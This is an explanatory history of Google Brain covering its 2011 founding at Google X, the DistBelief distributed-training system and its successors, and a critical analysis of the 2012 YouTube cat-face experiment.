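# The founding of Google Brain: Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado at Google X

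## How the project began at Google X, moved to Google Research and lost Andrew Ng

Google Brain was a research team at Google that built and studied neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all present-day AI. It began in 2011 as a part-time project of a few people, funded by Google X, the company's laboratory for long-range projects. It stopped being a separate team in 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind, its other AI laboratory. The three people usually named as its founders are Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers; and Greg Corrado, a colleague of Dean's with a background in neuroscience.

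Lewis-Kraus (2016), in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a long history of the team for the New York Times Magazine, calls Brain the first major commercial institution to invest in neural networks. That slightly overstates Brain's lead, since Microsoft scientists were presenting speech research based on the same techniques in 2011, as Markoff (2012) pointed out in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?*. Still, few companies invested so early or so heavily. By 2016 the team had created more than 1,000 projects in deep learning (work with neural networks of many layers), according to Fortune (2016). A year later, Google researchers, several of them in Brain, published the Transformer, the network design that today's large language models are based on. In *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called Brain the most important project to come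 out of X.

### Neural networks in 2010

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, adds up the results and a number $b$, and passes on $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where $f$ is a fixed, simple function. The adjustable numbers, $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $b$, are the network's parameters, which press accounts often call connections. Their values determine what the network does, and training is the search for good ones.

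The most direct way to train a neural network is with labelled data, meaning examples paired with the right answer, such as a recording with its transcript. The network produces an answer, and the program measures the error $E$. Gradient descent then moves every parameter $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step, using a small batch of examples each time. With unlabelled data, the network has to find patterns in the examples themselves.

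Neural networks were not new in 2010, and most computer scientists thought they had failed. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built an early one, the Perceptron, in the late 1950s, amid predictions that it would walk, talk and be conscious. Marvin Minsky and a colleague at MIT then published a book proving that networks with a single layer could not solve some very simple problems. The proof does not apply to networks with more layers, but in those it is hard to work out which of many parameters caused a wrong answer. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born researcher who later settled in Toronto, helped to revive a solution in the 1980s. Interest rose and then collapsed again. "We oversold it," Hinton told Lewis-Kraus, adding that there had not been enough computing power or data. Most AI researchers preferred to write down rules and facts for a computer to reason with. Lewis-Kraus puts the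 number of academics working on neural networks at a few dozen by early 2011, up from a handful five years before. That count must leave out many people who used small networks as a tool, but it suggests how few expected large ones to work.

### Project Marvin

Ng was one of those few, partly because of experiments that Adam Coates had run at Stanford, in which performance kept improving as the scale of training went up. Ng pitched Google Brain because these results convinced him of the value of scale, according to Summify's digest of his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If more data and bigger networks helped on a university's computers, a company with far more data and computing power was the place to find out how long the improvement would last. Ng has since recalled that a lot of his friends thought the project was a terrible idea.

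X was a natural place for Ng to take his proposal. Astro Teller, who has run the laboratory for most of its existence, explained its origins in *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin*. Google's founders wanted a separate part of the company to look for new problems instead of helping with current ones, and the young self-driving car project needed somewhere to operate. Sebastian Thrun, who had started the car project, co-founded X and brought Teller in. X agreed to fund Ng's project, apparently mainly because of the evidence on scale, though Thrun's time as a Stanford professor may also have helped.

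The result was Project Marvin, which Ng helped to set up while working for Google as a consultant. It was named after Minsky, even though his book had set back neural-network research. According to Lewis-Kraus, Dean ran into Ng one day in early 2011 in a microkitchen, one of the shared break rooms on Google's campus. Ng described the project and said it already had some promising results. Dean was interested and gave it his "20 percent", the share of working hours that Google expected employees to spend on something outside their main job. He soon suggested to Ng that they bring in Corrado. In late spring Quoc Le, one of Ng's best graduate students, arrived as the first intern. By then some of the engineers had dropped the official name and were calling the project Google Brain.

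As an undergraduate at the University of Minnesota in 1990, Dean wrote a thesis on how to train neural networks on many processors at once. He told the hosts of Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he had compared splitting the network among the processors with splitting the examples. His department's parallel computer had 32 processors, which let him train a slightly more interesting network, but not one that could solve a real problem. He came away thinking that neural networks were the right abstraction and that they needed far more computing power than anyone had. At Google he returned to both methods, and they went into DistBelief, the team's first software for training one network across many machines.

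Dean brought both technical expertise and influence within Google to the project. He had joined the company in 1999 as roughly its 25th employee and had worked on the core software beneath nearly every large system it ran. Markoff credits him with helping to design the software that lets Google break a program into many tasks and run them simultaneously, which is most of what training a very large network requires. He also had the standing to ask for thousands of machines, which a visiting professor probably could not have obtained alone.

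Ng supplied the research programme and the case for scale, and he had students like Le who already knew how to do the work. Corrado's contribution is less clear. Lewis-Kraus mentions his background in neuroscience and his joke that graduate school had taught him about neural networks only briefly, as a historical curiosity, and that he was glad he had been paying attention that day.

Accounts disagree about who counts as a founder. WIRED's *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) credits Ng alone. Fortune calls Dean a co-founder, and X's *The Moonshot Podcast* introduces the story through Ng and Dean. Lewis-Kraus writes that Dean, Corrado and Ng began together. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Le co-founded the team. Much of the disagreement is about what the founding was. If it was setting up Project Marvin, Ng did it, with whoever else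 "helped", and Dean came second. If it was forming the group that took the name Brain, Ng, Dean and Corrado were all founders, and Le is a borderline case, an intern who arrived within months and went on to lead the experiment that made the team famous. The second reading is better, because Project Marvin might well have stayed a consultant's side project without Dean.

Early 2011 is the best date for the start of the project. X gives 2011 in its short history, *Brain*, as do WIRED and Lewis-Kraus. Markoff wrote in June 2012 that the work had started "several years ago", which would put it before 2011, but he may have been writing loosely or including the earlier research at Stanford. Dean has given later dates. The abstract for his talk *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning* (Dean, 2015) says the effort began three years earlier, which would be around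 the start of 2012, and he told Latent Space that he began working on neural networks at Google in late 2011. He must have been involved before then, because the paper on the YouTube experiment, in which a network came to respond to cat faces, went online in December 2011 with Dean among its authors, and work of that size takes months. Late 2011 may be when he went from spending a fifth of his time on the project to a good deal more.

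### Out of X and into Google

The new group got results quickly. In the first year or so, according to Lewis-Kraus, Google's speech-recognition team replaced part of its system with a neural network and got the largest quality improvement anyone there had seen in 20 years. Much of the training behind these early successes used ordinary labelled data, such as speech files with correct transcripts. Lewis-Kraus attributes the gains to the computers and people Google put behind ideas that had existed since the 1980s and 1990s, rather than to a burst of new ideas.

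That success made Brain an odd fit for X. Teller describes the laboratory as a place for finding new problems, and Brain was proving good at Google's existing problems in speech, image search and translation. The team still had fewer than ten people when it left X and, according to Lewis-Kraus, only a vague sense of what might come of the work.

Sources disagree about when the project left X. X dates the team's return to Google to "late 2012". But Markoff reported on 25 June 2012 that the project had already moved to the division that housed the search business, citing Google's scientists. Lewis-Kraus describes the move before the cat paper, as though the team produced the paper after moving. Markoff's account deserves the most weight because he was writing at the time and relied on what the scientists told him. It also fits the other evidence best. He places the building of the cat network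 inside X, and the paper was online by December 2011, so the team most likely did the experiment at X, moved some time in the following months, and had already left when newspapers covered the work in June. X's "late 2012" may refer to some later formality, or it may be a slip of memory.

Sources also name the destination differently. Lewis-Kraus writes of Google's "broader research organization", and later accounts generally call it Google Research. Markoff names the search division instead, and Brain did have ties to search, since the abstract of Dean's 2015 talk still places him in Google's Knowledge Group. In practice, the move put Brain among the teams whose products it was improving.

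Lewis-Kraus adds in a parenthesis that the head of X once noted that Brain had paid for all of X's costs, a claim other writers have often repeated. It goes back to an interview Teller gave the New York Times in early 2015. The interviewer asked about X's responsibility for Google's bottom line, and then whether any product had delivered yet. Teller replied that Brain was producing value for Google "comparable to the total costs of Google X". Uberbin's *Astro Teller y el ROI de Google X* reprints the exchange, as does Barrie's *CRITICS BE DAMNED*, under a headline that Google's moonshots make money.

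People who later repeated Teller's answer made it stronger, changing "comparable" to "paid for" and treating "value" as money. Brain sold nothing, so its value to Google could only be an internal estimate of how much it had improved other products. Teller gave no figure or time period, and he was defending his laboratory's budget at the time.

No published figure exists for what Brain was worth, and the closest public figure for what X cost came a year later. Alphabet, the parent company that Google had created in the meantime, published the losses of its "other bets" for the first time. Fortune (2016) reported from the earnings announcement that these were $3.6 billion in 2015, nearly double the year before. That implies a loss of a little under $2 billion for 2014, the last full year before Teller spoke. This gives only a rough idea of what X cost, because the category included businesses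 outside X and the losses were costs minus revenue.

The claim is still plausible. Dean's abstract says Brain's software was used, among other things, to predict which advertisements people would click on. Google made most of its money from advertising, so even a small improvement there might well have earned enough to cover the costs of the laboratory, including its balloon and car projects. But the estimate comes from an interested party, and the available evidence doesn't confirm it.

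### Ng's two departures

Ng left Google Brain some time before he joined Baidu, the Chinese search company, but many accounts treat the two moves as one. Jefferson Public Radio (2014), for instance, reported that Baidu lured him "away from Google" in 2014, although he had stopped leading the team at least a year earlier.

Lewis-Kraus dates the first departure to Brain's second year, which means 2012, and links it to Hinton's arrival. Hinton wanted to leave the University of Toronto for only three months, and for contractual reasons Google had to hire him as an intern. At the training sessions Hinton, who was in his sixties, had to ask what an LDAP was (it is a user login). The 25-year-olds around him wondered who the old man was until somebody in the lunch queue called out that he had taken Hinton's course. Ng has counted Hinton as the third intern he recruited to the team, so the two must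 have overlapped, at least on paper.

A few months after Hinton's internship, he and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, achieved a huge improvement in the contest run on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Google made the three an offer, which they accepted, and Hinton joined permanently. He had assumed that the company wanted their intellectual property. "Turns out they were interested in us," he told Lewis-Kraus. WIRED's date of 2013 for his joining refers to this permanent move.

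*The man behind the Google Brain* (Siegel, 2013), a notice pointing readers to a profile in WIRED UK, still described Ng in May 2013 as building the system "in tandem with other researchers at Google". This does not fit easily with a departure in 2012. Magazine profiles are often months old by the time they appear, which may explain the discrepancy. Ng may also have kept some connection to the project after he stopped leading it. He had joined as a consultant while holding a professorship elsewhere, so he could have left gradually without ever resigning.

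Ng probably left to work on Coursera, the online-course company he founded with his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller. It opened to the public in 2012, the year Lewis-Kraus says Ng left, and with a new company whose audience was growing fast, he would have had little time for a second project. This explanation is inferred from the timing, as Lewis-Kraus mentions the departure only briefly and gives no reason for it.

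Dean took over the lead, apparently without ceremony. Markoff had described the team in June 2012 as led by both Ng and Dean, so Dean was already in charge when Ng left. In 2016 Lewis-Kraus called him only "the de facto head" of Brain; his official title was senior fellow. Under him the team grew to about a hundred people. Corrado also stayed and kept working with Dean. At a company retreat in February 2016, the two joined the director of Google Translate at lunch and told him to rebuild his product around a neural network. The director thought it might take three years, but they finished by the end of that year, as Dean had said they could.

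Ng's second move was to Baidu. He had recently become its chief scientist when he addressed a conference of start-ups in June 2014, according to MIT Technology Review. Baidu was spending heavily on deep learning and wanted someone to run a new AI team. By late 2016 that team had 1,300 people, more than ten times as many as Brain. While at Baidu, Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He later founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and two other AI businesses, Landing AI and AI Fund.

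Dean told Latent Space that Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, began with a one-page memo in which he argued that the company was being stupid to split its people and computers among rival projects in Brain, elsewhere in Google Research and at DeepMind. Brain ceased to be a separate team in April 2023, when Google merged it into Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, his long-time programming partner. Constantin reported that the website of the new company, Discovery Loop, listed two more founders whom Google had not mentioned: Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean, and Quoc Le.

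## How DistBelief trained one network on thousands of machines

Ng's case for scale required networks too large for any single computer to train in a reasonable time, so the team used DistBelief to train them. Dean, Corrado and colleagues, including Ng and Le, described the system in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012).

Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, already trained small networks quickly. But a GPU at the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and gave only a small speed-up when a network did not fit. At four bytes each, the 1.7 billion parameters of the team's largest network take up 6.8 gigabytes, not counting images or intermediate results. Researchers often shrank their data or networks to fit, which worked for speech but was a poor option for high-resolution images.

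Ordinary SGD was also a problem because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so a second machine can't start the next step early. Running the steps one after another takes far too long with a very large data set.

Google had thousands of servers with ordinary processors (CPUs), and the team decided to use those. Dean and Ghemawat had written Google's MapReduce software to run the pieces of a job on many machines at once, but Dean and his co-authors judged it unsuitable for training, which repeats the same calculation many times with slightly different parameters. According to *TensorFlow*, a 2016 paper by Abadi, Barham and colleagues on DistBelief's successor, systems like MapReduce keep their input fixed so that they can rerun any piece whose machine fails, and this makes every change to the parameters slow. One later training system of this type needed 20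 seconds to send out the parameters and collect updates from five machines.

### Splitting the network and copying it

DistBelief divides the work in both ways that Dean had compared in his undergraduate thesis. One of these, model parallelism, splits a single network across several machines. The user defines what each unit computes and which machine handles it, and the software passes the messages between machines. A machine sends a unit's output to another machine only if the unit is connected to units there, and sends it only once, however many connections there are.

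How much this helps depends on how the units connect. In a locally connected network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, so most connections stay inside one machine. In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from the whole layer below, and nearly every output has to be sent to other machines. The machines also finish at different times, so the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. For its largest networks, the team could efficiently use 32 machines with an average of 16 cores busy on each, or 512 cores in total, though Google could supply tens of thousands.

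The team used the remaining cores for data parallelism. They ran many complete copies of the network, called model replicas, and trained each one on a different part of the data. Each replica could span several machines. The replicas shared one set of parameters, which was split across a group of machines called the parameter server. If the group had ten machines, each would store and update a tenth of the parameters.

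### Downpour SGD

Downpour SGD is the method by which the replicas update those shared parameters. In its simplest form, each replica repeats four steps:

1. It fetches the current parameters from the parameter server.
2. It takes a small batch of examples from its own share of the data and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error for each parameter.
3. It pushes the gradient to the parameter server.
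4. The parameter server applies the gradient to whatever values the parameters have by then.

The method is asynchronous, so no replica waits for any other. If a machine fails, its replica stops and the rest keep training. In synchronous SGD, where all the replicas complete each step together, the same failure delays the whole run.

The cost is that gradients go stale. While one replica is computing, others will usually have changed the parameters, so its gradient belongs to values that are already out of date. Take a network with a single parameter $w$ and an error of $w^2/2$, so that the gradient is $w$ itself. Start at $w = 1$ with a step size of 0.8. Two steps in sequence give

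$$1 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2, \qquad 0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.04,$$

which is close to the best value, 0. Now suppose that two replicas both fetch $w = 1$, and each pushes a gradient of 1. The first update again gives 0.2, but the second gives $0.2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6$. A third stale gradient would take $w$ to $-1.4$, further from 0 than where it started. With a step size of 0.1 the problem almost disappears, as two steps in sequence give 0.81 and the stale version gives 0.8. Staleness does the most harm when steps are large.

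A replica may even fetch a mixture of parameters that never existed together, because the machines in the parameter server also work independently. Dean and colleagues admitted they had little theory to show that any of this was safe for neural networks, whose error can have many separate low points. They found it worked remarkably well anyway, especially with two additions.

One was Adagrad, an existing method that gives each parameter its own step size. If $\Delta w_{i,j}$ is the gradient of parameter $i$ at step $j$, then its step size at step $K$ is

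$$\eta_{i,K} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \Delta w_{i,j}^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that all the parameters share. After gradients of 3 and 4, the step size is $\gamma/\sqrt{9+16} = \gamma/5$. After gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 it is $2\gamma$. Parameters with large gradients therefore take more cautious steps, which is where stale gradients would otherwise do the most damage. Each machine in the parameter server can work this out from the gradients it receives, with no extra messages. The team's own explanation, offered as a conjecture, was that Adagrad steadies the most volatile parameters.

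The other addition was warm-starting, in which a single replica trains alone before the others join. In the speech experiments this took about ten hours. Warm-starting probably helps because the parameters change fastest at the beginning, when an old gradient is most misleading. With both additions, the team had almost no trouble with unstable training.

### Sandblaster L-BFGS

DistBelief offered a second training method, Sandblaster L-BFGS. L-BFGS computes the gradient over a large batch of data before it updates the parameters, and uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the error and choose a better direction for the update. The Sandblaster framework spreads this work over many machines. A coordinator sends the parameter server short commands, such as one to multiply two lists of numbers, so the billions of parameters never have to pass through one computer.

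The coordinator also hands out the data in small portions, so faster replicas process more of them. Near the end of a batch, it gives the same unfinished portion to several replicas and uses the first result, a technique borrowed from MapReduce. Replicas fetch parameters only once per batch, so Sandblaster needs much less network traffic than Downpour.

### The 2012 measurements

The team measured model parallelism separately. A fully connected speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Adding more machines slowed it down because the extra messages took more time than the extra processors saved. A locally connected image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. This was about 15% of a perfect 81-fold speedup, but it made a network of this size practical.

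The team compared the training methods on the speech network, which assigned each snippet of audio to one of several thousand categories of sound. Downpour with Adagrad on 200 replicas was the fastest, followed by Sandblaster on 2,000. The cluster reached the same accuracy as training on a GPU in less than a tenth of the time.

The runs in this comparison used different amounts of hardware. The team's stated aim was the best accuracy in the shortest time, regardless of what the machines cost, and the GPU baseline used a single card. If each of the 200 replicas ran on 8 machines, as the team's single-replica baseline did, the winning run used 1,600 machines. A tenfold gain from that much hardware is inefficient, though useful to a company that needs results quickly.

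Dean and colleagues also compared how long each method took to reach 16% accuracy with different numbers of machines and cores. Downpour with Adagrad was fastest with up to 2,000 cores. They thought Sandblaster might be faster with an extremely large number of cores, such as 30,000, but did not test it at that scale.

The DistBelief paper's experiments did not compare Downpour with its most obvious alternative, synchronous SGD with many replicas, so they showed that asynchronous training worked but not that it was necessary. The paper's main claim about size is also doubtful, because the abstract in the full text describes a network 30 times larger than any previously reported, while the figure in the official proceedings abstract is 100 times.

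### GPUs and TensorFlow

Within a year, some of the same people showed that a network of this size did not need thousands of processors. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of about a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Ng was a co-author, and Le helped them reproduce the cat experiment, for which DistBelief had used 1,000 machines. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter network on 16 machines in about three days.

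Coates and colleagues used GPUs with only 4 gigabytes of memory each, so the memory limit that had deterred the DistBelief team still applied. They got around it with model parallelism, splitting the network across the GPUs. This required InfiniBand, a much faster network link than Ethernet. They calculated that copying the parameters of even a 250-million-parameter network over Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds, while a GPU could compute a gradient in milliseconds per image. All the GPUs worked on the same batch, so there were no stale gradients.

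The Register (2013), citing WIRED, put the cost at about $20,000, compared with about $1 million for Google's machines. The $20,000 figure looks too low for the 16-machine cluster, since it would allow only about $310 for each of the 64 GPUs and nothing for the servers. It more likely refers to the three-machine version. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it would still be far below Google's.

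However, more parameters did not bring better results. The best face-detecting unit in the 11-billion-parameter network was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in a 1.8-billion-parameter network. Researchers could now train networks at this scale cheaply, but they did not yet know how to use that ability for learning from unlabelled images.

DistBelief was still a success inside Google. *TensorFlow*, the white paper on the system that replaced it, reports that by November 2015 more than 50 teams had used DistBelief to put neural networks into products (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015). Google had also used it to train the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. But in the blog post that announced TensorFlow, Dean and Monga (2015) wrote that DistBelief was hard to configure, handled only neural networks and depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that sharing research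 code was nearly impossible.

Researchers inside Google had trouble with DistBelief too. Abadi and colleagues explain that adding a new kind of layer meant writing C++, which many of them did not normally use, and that trying a new update rule meant changing the parameter server. Every replica also followed the same routine of fetching parameters, computing updates and pushing them back, which does not suit networks with loops, pairs of networks that train in turn, or programs that learn by playing video games. TensorFlow replaced the large ready-made layers with small mathematical operations that users could combine in Python, and the machines that held the parameters could run those operations as well. The team had designed DistBelief for clusters of CPUs and added GPU support later, whereas TensorFlow could run the same program on a cluster, a workstation or a phone.

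### The return to synchronous training

GPUs also weakened the case for Downpour. An earlier version of the 2016 TensorFlow paper points out that GPUs let researchers train with hundreds of machines instead of thousands, so synchronizing the machines might be faster than letting them run asynchronously, as Downpour did.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, ran the comparison that the 2012 paper had left out. Most of them worked at Google Brain, and one, Rajat Monga, had helped write DistBelief. They first measured staleness in an asynchronous run with 40 machines. On average, the parameter server had made 14.5 other updates before it applied a gradient for the top layer of the network, and 39 for the bottom layer. Gradients for the bottom layer are staler because a replica reads that layer's parameters first and computes its gradient last.

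To measure the effect of old gradients, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using deliberately delayed ones. Its error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% when the gradients were 20 steps old on average, and to 0.79% at 50 steps. Above about 15 steps, training became unstable unless they introduced the delay gradually, much as warm-starting does.

In synchronous training, each step has to wait for the slowest machine. In a run with 100 machines, most gradients arrived within two seconds, but the longest wait for a full set was 310 seconds. Adding a few backup machines shortens the wait. If a step needs gradients from 96 machines, 100 start work, and the parameter server uses the first 96 gradients and discards the rest. Sandblaster had used much the same method in 2012.

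On an ImageNet network, synchronous training with backups was about 0.5% more accurate than asynchronous training. It also finished 6 hours sooner with 106 machines and 18 hours sooner with 212, though 3 hours later with 53. This contradicted the usual argument for Downpour, that asynchronous training would have a greater advantage as the number of machines grew. The result suggests that Downpour suited the hardware the team had in 2011, when processors were slower and it needed many more of them, but was not a better way to train in general.

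### Training across distant data centres

Developers now usually train large language models synchronously, on thousands of chips connected by very fast links. The old problems have returned at this scale, because one faulty chip can stall all the others, and links between distant data centres are too slow to exchange updates at every step.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, addressed slow links between groups of chips by having each group train its own copy of the model for many steps before communicating. The system then averages how far each copy has moved and treats the result as a gradient. If a parameter starts at 1 and two copies move it to 0.6 and 0.8, the average movement is 0.3, and a plain step takes the shared value to 0.7. In practice they used a step with momentum, which carries over some of the previous movement. With eight groups, the method matched fully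 synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

Downpour already allowed something similar, since a replica could fetch and push only every few steps and update its own copy in between, but the team set both intervals to one step in its 2012 experiments. DiLoCo made long intervals work, but all the groups still had to exchange their results together. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spread out the traffic by sending one fragment of the model at a time while training continued, though the groups still had to synchronize.

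*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removed that requirement. Each group, or "learner", trains without waiting for the others, and a central "syncer" merges one fragment at a time. The syncer needs only a minimum number of learners to report, but it waits a little longer for late ones if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. One simulation had 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, or about one failure every 13 seconds. A single synchronous group did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could drop broken chips and continue. With sixteen learners, this rose to 86%.

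*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also provides evidence from real training. It reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than would have been possible with conventional synchronisation. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Douillard thanks Dean and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who both co-wrote the DistBelief paper, for advice.

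This revives much of Downpour. Independent copies send their results to a central set of parameters, and training continues when one of them fails. But Downpour's parameter server applied every gradient as it arrived, however old, while the syncer waits for several learners and combines their results. Inside each learner, the chips still train in lockstep. Asynchronous training has so far returned only between large groups of chips, where distance and breakdowns would cause long waits. Also, 12 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026.

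## What the cat experiment did and what it showed

The network that made the team famous learned from YouTube. Quoc Le, who led the experiment, wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces without anyone labeling which images contained one. Computer vision then relied on people to define features such as edges. Lewis-Kraus writes that this had felt like cheating to Le when he worked on computer vision in Australia.

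Ng had his own reason for avoiding labels. He recalls Hinton sketching an argument on a napkin at lunch around 2005. A human brain has about $10^{14}$ connections and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so if each connection stores a single bit, the brain has to take in $10^5$ bits every second. No parent names objects to a child nearly that fast, so most of what people know must come from unlabelled experience. Ng calls the argument crude, and it ignores whatever the brain has at birth, but it convinced him. Dean and Ng (2012) gave a more practical reason in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*. Labelling takes a lot of work, and there was comparatively little labelled data.

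### The network and its training

The team took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and reduced the frames to 200 by 200 pixels. They used these frames to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to convert an image into a different description and then rebuild the image from that description. The original image serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one.

The network had nine layers, arranged in three stages of three steps: filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation. In the filtering step, each unit computed a weighted sum of a small patch of its input, 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage. Pooling combined neighbouring filter outputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so a pattern gave much the same result if it moved slightly. Contrast normalisation then subtracted the local average and divided by the local variation, which stopped bright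 or high-contrast areas from dominating. Each unit had its own weights, whereas many image networks reuse the same filter at every position. This is largely why the network had about 1 billion parameters, when most networks in use had between 1 and 10 million.

In each stage, training looked for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\left\lVert W_2W_1^{T}x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j\left(W_1^{T}x^{(i)}\right)^2}\right).$$

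Here $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of $m$ training images or, in the higher stages, the output of the stage below for that image. The filter weights $W_1$ turn it into a description, and the weights $W_2$ turn the description back into an image. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original.

If the reconstruction error were the only term, a network with enough units could minimise it by copying the image, without learning anything useful. The second term, the sparsity penalty, discourages this. It adds up the outputs of the $k$ pooling units. $H_j$ is a fixed list of weights that determines which filters pooling unit $j$ combines, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the square root smooth near zero. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error, and the team used 0.1.

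If $\epsilon$ is ignored, two pooling units with outputs of 5 and 0 add 5 to the penalty's sum, while outputs of 3 and 4 add 7, although the squares total 25 in both cases. Training therefore favours descriptions in which a few pooling units respond strongly and most stay near zero. If 3 and 4 are instead the outputs of two filters within one pool, they add only $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Filters that tend to respond to the same images therefore add less to the sum when they share a pool, and this helps the pooled unit tolerate small changes in what it responds to.

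Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. DistBelief spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and trained five copies with asynchronous SGD, while the parameter server held the shared parameters in 256 parts. The five copies used 845 machines, so many of the parts must have shared a machine.

Some coverage confused the 16,000 processor cores with 16,000 computers. The New York Times headlined Markoff's story "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000", though his text referred to processors. The same mistake appears in the title of an entry in the online timeline History of Information, *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity*. Markoff also wrote that the scientists had turned the processors "loose on the Internet", but the network received only a fixed set of still frames. Dean and Ng added to the confusion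 by informally describing the network as a "newborn brain" that watched YouTube for a week.

### How the team found the face unit

The team needed labelled images to find out whether any unit had become a face detector, so they put together 37,000, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted any response above the threshold as "face", and kept the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. They then reported the accuracy of the best unit in the network.

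That unit was right 81.7% of the time. Most of the images had no face in them, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 64.8%. That program would have made 13,026 mistakes, while the best unit made about 6,800, roughly half as many.

The team repeated the test for human bodies and for cats, keeping the same proportion of positive images. They also ran several controls:

| Accuracy (%) | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
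|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit, same network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| K-means, a clustering method | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary autoencoder with six layers | 70.9 | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

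The team's results for the best units vary slightly from table to table, and one gives 74.6% for cats.

The linear filters were 100,000 patches from the training images, which the team compared directly with the test images. The best filter did quite well on faces, probably because the test faces looked fairly alike, but much worse on cats. K-means and the ordinary autoencoders also had 1,000 machines for three days, so computing power alone doesn't explain the difference. The network's design mattered too, since without contrast normalisation the best unit's accuracy fell to 71.8% for bodies and 69.3% for cats.

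In perhaps the most informative control, the team removed every training image in which existing software detected a face, then trained the network again. The best face unit then scored 72.5%, below the best linear filter, so the original unit's accuracy came mostly from the faces in the YouTube frames. The original unit also kept responding when the team shifted a face, changed its size or used photographs of a head turning away from the camera, though nobody had designed it to.

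The team chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy. This normally inflates a result, but here the effect was probably small. The network with random weights went through the same selection and gained only 2.2 percentage points over always answering "no". With 37,000 images, the sampling error of an accuracy near 80% is about $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/37{,}000}\approx0.002$, or 0.2 percentage points, so picking the best of a great many units would not add much by chance.

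The selection matters more when judging what the experiment showed. The network learned its features without labels, but people needed thousands of labelled images to find out which unit responded to faces. They also decided what to look for and named the concepts afterwards. Faces, bodies and cats were obvious choices for images from YouTube. According to Lewis-Kraus, the network also responded strongly to a pattern like a cross between an ottoman and a goat. Nobody had a test set for that pattern, and many other units may well have responded to patterns that had no name.

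The ghostly cat face that appeared in the newspapers is an image the researchers computed after training, by searching for the input that would make the cat unit respond most strongly. It is not a frame from a video.

### The ImageNet result

The team's main evidence that the method was useful came from ImageNet, although the cat unit got the attention. They first trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube and ImageNet, a stage called unsupervised pretraining. They then added a classifier for each ImageNet category and adjusted the whole network using labelled ImageNet photographs.

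On the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, the network chose the right one for 15.8% of the images. The best earlier result was 9.3%, so the relative improvement was 70%, which Markoff rounded up to "roughly doubling". History of Information converts 15.8% into 3,200 recognised items, which misreads the figure as a share of the categories. The network was still wrong about five times out of six, but a random guess would be right less than 0.005% of the time.

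The team's control run does not support Dean and Ng's claim that the improvement came from the vast amounts of unlabelled data on the web. When the team started from random weights and used only the labelled images, the network reached 13.6%. Training a large network on labelled photographs in the ordinary way therefore accounted for 4.3 points of the 6.5-point gain, or about two thirds, and unsupervised pretraining added the other 2.2.

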